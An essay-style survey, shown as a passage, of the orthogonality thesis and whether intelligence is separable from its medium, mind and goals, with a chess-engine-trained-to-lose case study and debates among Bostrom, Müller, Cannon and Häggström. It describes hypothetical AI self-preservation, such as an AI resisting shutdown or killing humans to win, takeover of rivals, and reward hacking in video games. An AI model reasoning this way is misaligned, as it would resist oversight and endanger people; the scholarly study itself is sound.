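# Whether intelligence is separable from its substrate: the orthogonality thesis and structural accounts of intelligence

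## What it means for intelligence to be separable

Intelligence is separable if one could describe, move or enlarge a system's ability to solve problems independently of the rest of the system. A car engine is separable in this way, since a mechanic can move it to another car and the new owner can drive wherever she likes. An athlete's fitness is the condition of heart, lungs, muscles and habits together, so no surgeon could take it out and give it to someone else. Philosophers of mind and of artificial intelligence disagree about whether intelligence is more like an engine or more like fitness.

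The orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim that intelligence is separable. It is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Critics reply that intelligence is a property of a whole organised system. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different things, because "separable" covers at least three claims, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

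### Agents, goals and intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about particular outcomes, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a company. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions filing a tax return, which hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake but which prevents trouble that would interfere with things people do want. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people value survival for its own sake, but a machine might place no final value on it and still have reason to keep running until its job was done.

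The usual way to make a goal exact is a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Write P(o | π) for the probability of outcome o if the agent adopts policy π (a plan for what to do in each situation). The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o),

with the sum running over all outcomes, and an ideal agent adopts the policy with the highest total. The goal sits in U. Working out P is prediction and finding the best π is planning, and neither requires U to be about anything in particular. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article, makes the same split with paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips has to know how many a given policy would yield, and how to find a policy that yields a lot of them. Those are questions of fact, and someone who only wanted to be paid for the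 paperclips could answer them just as well.

Being able to write down a utility function U for an agent does not show that the agent has a separate part that stores it. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending a version of Bostrom's thesis, says that in an agent built to match the formula, the utility function comes "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". But the essay grants that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans do not work like that. It also points out that any agent making a finite number of decisions maximises some utility function. This is a weak claim, since one can always define a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

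In this debate, intelligence means instrumental reasoning, which Bostrom describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition deliberately leaves out wisdom and the question of which ends are worth having. *General purpose intelligence* suggests "efficiency" as a better word, because all that counts is whether the agent achieves its goals across varied situations, whatever goes on inside it.

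### Three separations

Intelligence might be separable from any of the following:

- **Its physical medium.** Could the same intelligent process run in silicon as well as in neurons?
- **The organisation of the rest of the mind.** Is there a reasoning part that someone could remove and reuse, without the memories, emotions and habits around it?
- **Final goals.** Is there, for any given goal, a possible agent that pursues it with great intelligence?

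Claims about whether intelligence is separable are easy to confuse because "substrate" has more than one meaning. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (Thagard, 2022) uses "substrate independence" to mean independence from any particular kind of physical implementation. A critic who says that intelligence depends on its substrate may mean that it depends on a body, a set of emotions or a social world rather than on a particular material.

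### The medium, in principle and in practice

A process is medium-independent if it can run in different materials. Morse code is the standard example. A message needs short signals, long signals and pauses, which a lamp, a buzzer or marks in a notebook can all supply. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) uses digestion as a contrast. A machine that broke down no food would not be digesting, however closely its workings resembled a stomach's.

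For intelligence to be separable from its substrate, it must be medium-independent, meaning that it doesn't depend on handling any particular physical thing. This requires more than having several mechanisms that could do the job. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini point out on The Brains Blog that there are many ways to transport people, but all of them have to handle people. Computation isn't tied to a medium in this way, since a method for solving a mathematical problem works on paper, in a machine or sometimes in the head. If thinking is computation, it is therefore medium-independent in principle.

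Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, remarks that running Microsoft Word on a Babbage machine (a nineteenth-century design for a computer made of gears) is mathematically possible, but that nobody could build one big and fast enough. She therefore proposes a stricter notion than medium independence in principle. A system's functioning is practically medium-independent if and only if some formal description of the system both accounts for every capacity that investigators have found in it and could feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon in place of living cells.

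For brains, she argues, the two conditions conflict. Artificial neural network models of brain areas run on silicon, but they leave out the chemistry and so reproduce only some of what the tissue does. A description that included the molecules might reproduce all of it but require too much computation to run. Digital computers avoid this conflict because engineers designed them to. Only two ranges of voltage matter in a binary circuit, and engineers add fans and other equipment to keep everything else from interfering.

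Chirimuuta uses the example of a forearm used for signalling to show how a code can depend on its material. If the only signals are "up" and "down", the arm carries one bit. If every angle is a different signal, it carries far more, but the code then needs something that bends like an arm. Exploiting a material's quirks takes little energy, but it ties the code to that material. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy, so on this account they probably exploited such quirks. She quotes figures of about 17 watts for a brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, though the two hardly do the same work. Thagard had already argued from energy needs that substrate independence is less plausible than it looks.

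Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible. Anderson and Piccinini, answering an earlier statement of her argument, say she has shown only that the brain's *implementation* of its computations depends on the medium, as every implementation does. Both can be right, because what a computation is and what can feasibly be built are different questions. Her case against feasibility rests on the premise that evolution favors efficiency, and she leaves to future work an estimate of the resources needed to simulate the chemistry of a neural circuit. It also concerns the full range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She allows that digital networks may already have an "alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call intelligence, and that would be enough for instrumental reasoning in Bostrom's thin sense.

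### Why none of the three follows from another

Suppose engineers could scan a particular human brain and run all of it on a computer, which is called whole brain emulation. The person's intelligence would then run on a different medium, but their memories, temper and habits would be copied with it. Bostrom thinks the emulation might also inherit the person's motivations, provided the copying does not corrupt them. Medium independence therefore gives no reason to think that intelligence can be separated from the rest of the mind or combined with different goals.

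Even if only living tissue could think, goals could still vary enormously within that tissue, as they already do to some extent. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill had brains of nearly identical architecture. The part of a mind that reasons might also be removable yet still depend on living tissue, just as surgeons can move a kidney from one living body to another but not into a machine.

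Even if an agent's reasoning part could be removed, it might work with only some goals. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent design whose goals can only be formulated as functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to give it a goal about large diamonds in the outside world.

Even if intelligence always needs an integrated system, it does not follow that some goals are incompatible with intelligence. Suppose every intelligent agent is fully integrated, with no part that anyone could reuse. There could still be a different system for every goal: one whose perception, curiosity and habits all developed around paperclips, another whose faculties all developed around justice, and so on, with nothing in common between them. The orthogonality thesis requires only that such a system be possible for each goal, not that the systems share a component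 that works with every goal.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis state it as a claim about which agents can exist. Arbital phrases it as "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", over the whole space of designs, and denies that every design has to suit every goal. *General purpose intelligence* also treats the thesis this way, and sets aside whether one agent could change from one goal to another. Bostrom allows that an agent may not count as having a set of motivations unless they are "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes".

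An argument that intelligence and goals are integrated counts against the orthogonality thesis only if it also gives a reason why no integrated system could intelligently pursue some particular goal. Otherwise, it bears only on the practical question of how hard it would be to produce an agent with a chosen goal. If intelligence is not a separate part that can be reused, a designer who wants an agent with a new goal may have to develop a new mind. Bostrom's thesis does not imply that this would be easy. He says in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice.

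### A chess engine told to lose

Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, is simple enough to separate into parts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a neural network gives each position a value, and a search procedure called alpha-beta uses these values to find the best move. Alpha-beta looks ahead through moves and replies, assuming that each side plays for its own advantage, and skips any sequence of moves that one player would have avoided by choosing a better move earlier.

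Stockfish's ability to play chess is easy to separate from its medium. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, a single program file detects the features of the user's processor and runs suitable code, and the release adds native support for RISC-V, an open chip design. These chips are all silicon, so switching between them is not a change of material in Chirimuuta's sense, but she sees no reason why machines made from a different class of components could not do the same tasks somewhat less efficiently.

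A chess engine can also be given the goal of losing, scoring 1 for being checkmated and 0 for anything else. The rules of chess stay the same, except that neither side may resign. The opponent tries equally hard not to win, because losing to a willing winner takes no skill. The search procedure needs no change. The tree of legal moves is the same, one side's gain is still the other's loss, and with unlimited time alpha-beta would find a forced loss as surely as a forced win. Composers of chess problems set puzzles of this type, called selfmates.

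But time is limited, and the engine has to judge most positions without playing them out. *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, a forum thread opened by Birchfield (2021), discusses a modified engine called Badfish. In it, the chess programmer H. G. Muller explains that to make an unwilling opponent win, a player first needs the same large advantage in material as in ordinary chess, and uses it to strip the opponent down to a king and a few pawns. He therefore calls it a common misconception that flipping the sign of the evaluation, so that bad positions count as good, is enough. Another programmer, Uri Blass, posted a demonstration against a program that moves at random. White captured every black piece, promoted a pawn to a second queen, and on move 65 got a black pawn to deliver mate. Muller sees the same pattern in Nim, a game of taking sticks from heaps, where good play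 is the same whether the last stick wins or loses, until only one heap has more than one stick in it.

Some of what the network has learned would therefore still be useful, and yet its output would be wrong with either sign. It scores positions for winning, and the engine now needs to know its chances of forcing a loss. (How badly the crude versions do is unclear. One member of the forum found Badfish fine at not winning and poor at forcing its opponent to win, while another could not even draw against Andworst, an engine whose author had inverted the evaluation. These are impressions, with no match results behind them.)

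A proper losing engine would need a new network, and training one is a large part of the work of building an engine. Stockfish's developers train theirs on hundreds of billions of positions, which they rescore with a strong network from Leela, another chess program. Much of Stockfish's strength comes from its network. When the developers first tested a learned network against their hand-written evaluation, in 2020, the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 games and lost 8,543.

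The rules for discarding moves can fail when their assumptions don't hold. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) describes a common shortcut in which the program has the player whose turn it is pass, then searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If that player still stands well enough, the program skips the full search. This shortcut assumes that moving is better than passing, which is false in zugzwang, a position in which any move makes things worse. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but not in endgames, especially when a player has only a king and pawns left.

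An engine that is trying to lose steers for those endgames. An opponent with a king and two pawns who does not want to win would pass if the rules allowed it, and often fails to avoid winning only because it has to move. With the shortcut switched on, the search would let the opponent pass, score the position as safe for the opponent, and discard the line that forces the engine's loss.

Chess programmers already work with this division between what carries over and what does not. Fairy-Stockfish, a descendant of Stockfish, plays many variants of chess from rules in a configuration file, and the set-up that Sadler describes gives it a separate network file for a variant such as the one where pawns can move sideways. (Antichess, where the player who loses every piece wins, looks like the losing game but is a poor test. By the rules in Lichess' *Antichess*, captures are compulsory and check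 is no threat, so the game has changed along with the goal.)

A version of the chess engine Stockfish designed to lose would run on the same chips and use the same search as the ordinary version, and nothing known about chess suggests that it couldn't be very good at losing. It would still need its own way of evaluating positions and its own rules for which moves to ignore. A programmer can find and replace those parts in Stockfish. A large neural network doesn't have labeled parts like these, and only experiments can show how much of its skill consists of shortcuts that serve one goal.

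## Bostrom's argument that intelligence and final goals are independent

Bostrom argues briefly for the orthogonality thesis at the start of his 2012 paper. He challenges the assumption that an intelligent machine would want roughly what people want, adopts a definition of intelligence that doesn't assume any particular goals, and responds to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth wanting. Most of the rest of the paper concerns a companion claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival.

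### The space of possible minds

Imagine a space with a point for every possible mind. Bostrom thinks all human minds lie close together in it, and that people overlook this because they have only ever had to tell humans apart. On this scale Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill are close neighbors. (He grants in a footnote that differences which look small can matter greatly to how a brain works.)

People also see human motives where there are none. This is harmless when someone jokes that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate, but the same habit can distort serious predictions. Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, without asking why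 a giant insect would be attracted to her.

An AI could be stranger than the alien, which would at least have evolved and so might well care about food, injury, predators or its young. If its species were social, it might also care about loyalty and reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

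Arbital argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. Arbital acknowledges that this argument works equally well for any property. A large number of possible designs also doesn't guarantee that one of them has the property, because the property may be impossible. There are infinitely many computer programs, but none can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The number of possible minds is a good reason to distrust one's intuitions about what an AI "would" want, but showing that intelligence can be combined with any goal requires an argument about intelligence itself.

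### Two axes

Bostrom argues that intelligence, understood as a search for effective plans, can work "in the service of any goal", because what the utility function counts makes no difference to the search. He therefore pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. He concludes that the two are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" or, as he restates it, that almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle" go with almost any final goal.

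The graph and the restatement are not quite equivalent. "Freely vary" can suggest that an agent's intelligence gives no clue to its goals, which is a claim about how often combinations of the two occur, while the restatement is only about which combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this confusion to the word "orthogonal", which people on a statistics website mostly took to mean "uncorrelated". In a poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the polls themselves may have caused some of the confusion. The graph is also awkward because goals have no natural order, so it is unclear what being further along that axis would mean.

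Bostrom's argument supports only the claim about possibility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes him to claim only that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Predicting what an AI will want requires further evidence about how AI systems get their goals. As the forum post points out, developers overwhelmingly want not to wipe out the world, and this might affect the outcome more than the number of conceivable goals does.

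### What the thesis adds to Hume

*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post about the book version of the argument, discusses what it calls the motivating belief objection. According to this objection, some true beliefs motivate by themselves, so that nobody can grasp that cruelty is wrong without being moved to avoid it. More intelligent agents presumably hold more true beliefs, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire this belief and the motive with it, and could not have cruelty as its goal. The objection fails if the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. On his view, the belief that it is raining sends people indoors only if they want to stay dry.

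Someone could accept Hume's theory and still reject the orthogonality thesis. Hume held that action requires a desire, but this leaves open whether agents at every level of intelligence can have every desire. Perhaps nobody can become a great scientist without wanting to understand things for their own sake. Hume would still be right that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone, but great scientific intelligence would always come with curiosity as a final goal. Bostrom also needs to claim that there are no such links between intelligence and final goals, or almost none.

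He can also do without Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, Bostrom says, the thesis could be true for any of these reasons:

- An agent might have standing desires so strong that they override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- A system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, and yet its designers could make it pursue any given goal.

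The blog post's author expects a staunch moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts for agents to discover, to reject the appeal to overriding desires, because such a person would expect moral beliefs to override desires. The author says little about the alien system except that it is hard to imagine, partly because it is so unclear what would correspond to a belief.

The claim that an agent could be intelligent without having the motivating beliefs is harder to dismiss. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* compares it with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution favors beliefs that help genes survive, whether or not they are true. An agent might likewise get what it wants while being wrong, or having no opinion, about some subjects, plausibly including morality. An agent that deals with people needs to predict what they will call wrong and how they will react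 to it, but these are facts about people, and the agent could get them right without deciding what is wrong.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers count an agent as rational only if its ends are reasonable. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares in the usual way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but when planning ahead, he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day.

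Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because by intelligence he means only skilful planning, and the man could be an excellent planner whether or not his very strange preference is irrational. On Monday, he would book a painful operation for Tuesday to spare himself a mild headache on Wednesday. Knowing that he will feel differently in the morning, he might also pay a large non-refundable deposit to discourage himself from cancelling.

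Bostrom gives the same reply about morality. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and act on, he thinks an agent could be superb at instrumental reasoning while lacking some other faculty that full rationality or full moral understanding requires. This assumes that the missing faculty is separate enough that an agent could lack it and be no worse at prediction and planning. Parfit's example makes that easy to believe for one odd preference about Tuesdays, but it is much less clearly true for something as wide-ranging as the capacity to see why anything matters.

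### How much the qualifications exclude

Bostrom qualifies his graph in three ways. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. For goals to belong to an agent, they may have to be integrated with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

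In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints "weak". Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, replied that at least two of them are strong. He argued that for any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex for it to have. Innumerable purposes also undermine the agent pursuing them, even if it cannot rewrite its own mind, because an agent that can change its surroundings can destroy whatever it depends on.

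Two years later, in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Cannon found that Bostrom had dropped the word "weak" from the corresponding passage of his book *Superintelligence*. Cannon still thought that the qualifications, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis. But he accepted a milder version, that final goals could vary far more among possible intelligences than our experience of people and animals suggests.

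Cannon is right that one corner of Bostrom's graph is empty, because a system as simple as a thermostat cannot have a goal as complex as justice. But calling the excluded goals "innumerable" doesn't show how much this matters, since the remaining goals are innumerable too. Memory limits also loosen as intelligence rises, so they hardly affect the highly intelligent agents that people worry about. Among self-undermining goals, only one such as becoming stupid at once conflicts with intelligence from the start. An agent that wanted to settle a hard mathematical question and then erase itself would have good reason to stay highly intelligent until it had the answer. Cannon's better point is that an agent that could exist with some goal might not keep it, whereas Bostrom's graph shows only which agents could exist at a given moment.

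### Weak, strong and practical forms

People who accept or reject "the orthogonality thesis" may mean quite different things by it. The weak form is that, for any tractable goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. Yudkowsky's strong form is that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The practical form is that real methods of building AI can set goals and abilities independently.

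The word "tractable" excludes goals that any agent would fail to achieve. Arbital's examples are making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and making a scrambled code calculated from the quantum state of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible. Failure at either goal would not show that intelligence and goals are connected. Arbital also allows exceptions for goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

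Bostrom restates his thesis using the words "could in principle", which makes it the weak form without an explicit condition about tractability. He adds in a footnote that a possible combination of intelligence and goal need not be easy to produce, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence, so he does not assert the practical form. He also says that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which counts against the practical form.

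The version of Stockfish designed to lose at chess fits the weak form of the thesis, since it could surely be very good at losing. It also fits the strong form, since nothing suggests a handicap beyond the difficulty of forcing an unwilling opponent to win. But the practical form would be only partly true of it, because its programmers could not simply change the goal and keep all of the skill.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers some evidence for the practical form. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a rule for awarding points, called a reward function, and the system learns to collect as many points as it can. Developers can train systems to do well on almost any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare. A capable system can evidently pursue a pointless goal. Dung cites some that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring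 of video games, for instance by moving in circles forever to pick up points.

This is evidence about goals only if the reward function determines the system's goal. Dung thinks it does if a goal is understood thinly, as a pattern in behavior. He leaves open whether any reward function could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some could, the goals of very capable systems built this way would be limited, although the weak form might still be true.

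### The agent paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky begins his argument for the strong form by imagining aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. According to Arbital, working out how to make the paperclips would pose no special intellectual difficulty. People would still harvest food, since they would see that starving is bad for production. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same factual questions about which plans produce the most. So if someone could do the job well for pay, an agent that wanted paperclips could do it at least as well.

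The weak form would be true even if the only possible paperclip-maximiser were contorted and inefficient, as long as it was highly intelligent. The comparison with a paid worker is meant to support the strong form, that wanting paperclips does not handicap an agent. According to Arbital, the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, because a paid agent would need no blind spot and could be more intelligent. It would also be false if some goals made it unusually hard for an agent to ensure that it, or any successor it built, kept pursuing them.

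The argument has a gap. The people the aliens pay are already intelligent, and their minds formed while they were pursuing human ends, such as curiosity, pride in good work and the wish to be understood. Their success would show that a mind with those values can work to make paperclips. The further conclusion that a mind with no final goal except paperclips could do equally well assumes that the ability does not depend on the values.

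In the case of curiosity, Arbital answers that if studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a capable paperclip-maximiser would see this as well as we do, and would study it. Anyone who predicts that it would neglect physics is claiming to know a better plan for making paperclips than the agent does. This is a good answer for an agent that can already judge which inquiries are worthwhile, but it does not explain how an agent could acquire that judgment if it had never been curious about anything but paperclips. This gap matters most for the practical form of the thesis, since someone would have to train or build the agent. The strong form would be undermined only if no uncurious agent could possibly be as good as a curious one.

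Arbital also reports that Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thought it unlikely but worth taking seriously that only some tractable goals can survive reflection in powerful systems with limited computing resources. Goals about the system's own sensory inputs might survive because they are easy to check when the system retrains parts of itself, while goals about human welfare might not. This would contradict the strong form and be bad for people, since the goals that designers most want to install might not last.

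### Any environment, or only some

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "strong" and "weak" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment where the two are compatible. An agent could thus satisfy Yudkowsky's strong form, with no internal handicap, and still be a counterexample to theirs because of the other agents in its environment.

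They describe an AI that needs a favor from someone called Alice and promises to reward her for it. Once Alice has done the favor, the AI would lose something and gain nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and refuses. But suppose the AI visibly rewrites its utility function to put a high penalty on breaking promises. Alice can then trust it, so she does the favor, and the AI ends up better off by the standard of its old goal, even after rewarding her.

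This change makes sense only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to it. An AI facing a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes. An AI among many equals, all struggling to survive, might replace almost all of its original goal with whatever made others treat it well. Miller and colleagues count this against orthogonality because whether the AI makes the change depends on how intelligent it is.

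As with Cannon's self-undermining purposes, this concerns whether an agent would keep a goal, not whether it could have one. Bostrom had already listed credible commitments among the reasons an agent might change its own final goals, and he evidently saw no conflict with his thesis. The 2020 paper adds an explanation of when agents would make such changes, and predicts that competition could push agents with very different starting points toward nearly the same goals.

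A more recent essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, makes a broader case of this kind. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maximiser is possible in principle, but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition would be likely to produce one. As such an agent learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what still counted as a paperclip, while rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not. An agent might escape this pressure by defeating all its rivals early. The essay calls this possibility the real crux, and responds that permanent control of everything would itself be an enormous intellectual task.

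That answer gives a dominant agent a reason to keep getting smarter, but the agent could still want intelligence only as a means of making paperclips. The essay doesn't measure how much an odd goal would burden an agent. One commenter doubted that selection favors intelligence so reliably, since ants do well by fitting their surroundings. The essay does list findings that would count against its view, such as very capable models that keep their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes radically.

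### Whether the definition does all the work

Readers may suspect that the thesis is true only because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, it can obviously be combined with any goal.

However, Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true. Suppose researchers discovered that no agent can plan well across many subjects unless it values truth for its own sake. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense would then always come with a particular final goal, and the thesis would be false. Arbital similarly describes orthogonality as meant to be true in practice, not by virtue of a sneaky definition.

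In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, like "health", so any definition of it reflects someone's values. They use "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is purely a means to whatever ends an agent has, and point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Researchers who thought of it that way might try to build machines that could disagree with the goals people gave them.

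They equate the instrumentality thesis with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the first is a choice about what to call intelligence, while Bostrom's is a claim about which agents could exist, and that claim stays the same whatever word we use. If a machine that maximises paperclips can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, then declining to call it intelligent would not make it any less powerful, as Arbital remarks. Bostrom says he focuses on instrumental reasoning because it is the most relevant concept for working out what different systems would do.

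Under this narrow definition, the thesis does not show that an agent with intelligence in some richer sense could have any goal. An argument that relies on the thesis but then uses "intelligence" in a broader sense would need to justify the shift.

### General intelligence and the ability to question a goal

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the standard argument for AI risk contains this mistake. (Michael Cannon is not the Cannon who wrote about self-undermining purposes.) They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

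They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. A machine that escapes human control has *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal without questioning it. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

One way to repair the argument would be to use general intelligence throughout. But people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and it would be odd if a mind that far surpassed ours at everything could not. The other way is to use instrumental intelligence throughout, but Müller and Cannon doubt that such a machine would be so dangerous. A chess program finds excellent moves within the "frame" of the board, but it doesn't search for options outside it, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent.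 To threaten humanity, it would need to step outside that frame and recognize that electricity, computing power and its own survival all affect its chances of winning. They compare this ability to that of a general, who must keep redefining the problem, while a foot soldier carries out orders. They ask what would stop a machine that can step back that far from stepping back further and questioning whether winning at chess is worth it.

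Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary super-version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. According to the theory they criticise, this machine could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that there is no such line. A superintelligent machine could consider any thought that a human can, and it could certainly ask whether its goal was a good one. It would then need some standard for comparing goals. Suppose that a paperclip-maximiser wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. While it is still deciding, its goal is still paperclips,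 so what it asks is which choice leads to more of them:

switch only if E[paperclips | switch] > E[paperclips | keep],

where E stands for the expected number. Switching will almost always lose. An exception would be an even more powerful AI that threatened to destroy the agent and every paperclip it could find, but offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the agent took up ecosystem preservation. The agent would agree, and it would give up its goal for the sake of that very goal. On this account even goal revision is instrumental reasoning, so one kind of intelligence is enough for both premises.

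Häggström's account of the Go machine's moral beliefs is less convincing. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true, and points out that intelligence should make some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing all humans has negative utility would be false, other things being equal. But the machine could understand what people mean by "wrong," agree that killing everyone is wrong in that sense, and do it anyway. *Orthogonality*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a fable about birds for whom a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. An alien with other aims would agree with them that thirteen is correct but wouldn't be trying to build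 correct nests.

Müller and Cannon invited criticism on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One commenter replied that agents can consider whatever propositions they like, but "that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them". Another pointed out that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Adolf Hitler both had general intelligence and pursued very different goals for years. Müller and Cannon told a further critic that they assume only that the results of reflecting on goals would not be random. This modest assumption gives no reason to expect the results to be good for people.

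They have a stronger case when they ask why an agent's present goal must always govern its reflection. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent agent could not rise above its concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip-maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. One could say this about any agent that changed its mind, so it is not evidence that actual agents have fixed final goals. Häggström admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in his reply, and he doubts whether people have final goals at all.

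He also concedes that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and whoever discovered it had to act on it. He doubts that all three hold, but he doesn't rule it out. Even if they did, he notes, humanity might not be saved, since the true morality could favor replacing us with something happier. There may also be intermediate cases between every intelligent agent ending up with the same goal and almost any goal being able to last. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that reflection might lead agents to one of several stable goals, depending on where they started.

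Dung doubts that even this combination of views would be enough. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments necessarily motivate. Internalists already have to explain the amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. They usually reply that this person does not make genuine moral judgments, not that such a person could not exist. Dung does not find this reply comforting, because internalists could say the same of a machine that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

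Dung thinks that to undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Müller and Cannon instead start with an agent that can already think about anything and ask why it would keep its goal.

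## Ideal agents with a replaceable goal, and the machine they run on

To choose a plan by expected utility, an ideal agent needs to know how likely each outcome is under each plan. In an unfamiliar world it has to work this out first, and the expected utility formula doesn't specify how. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, an idealised agent, to do this in any world that a computer could simulate. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis like AIXI because its goal is a single replaceable term, while critics of the thesis like it because its performance turned out to depend on a detail that Hutter had first treated as minor.

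### How AIXI chooses an action

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent and its world taking turns: the agent acts, then the world returns an observation and a number, the reward. At the start, the agent has no information about the rules that connect its actions to the observations and rewards.

AIXI treats every computer program that could produce such answers as a possible account of its world. It discards the programs that conflict with what has happened so far and weighs the rest by simplicity. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. For every policy π, AIXI then works out V(π, q), the total future reward if q were the true account, and adopts the policy with the highest weighted sum:

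π* = argmax over π of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q),

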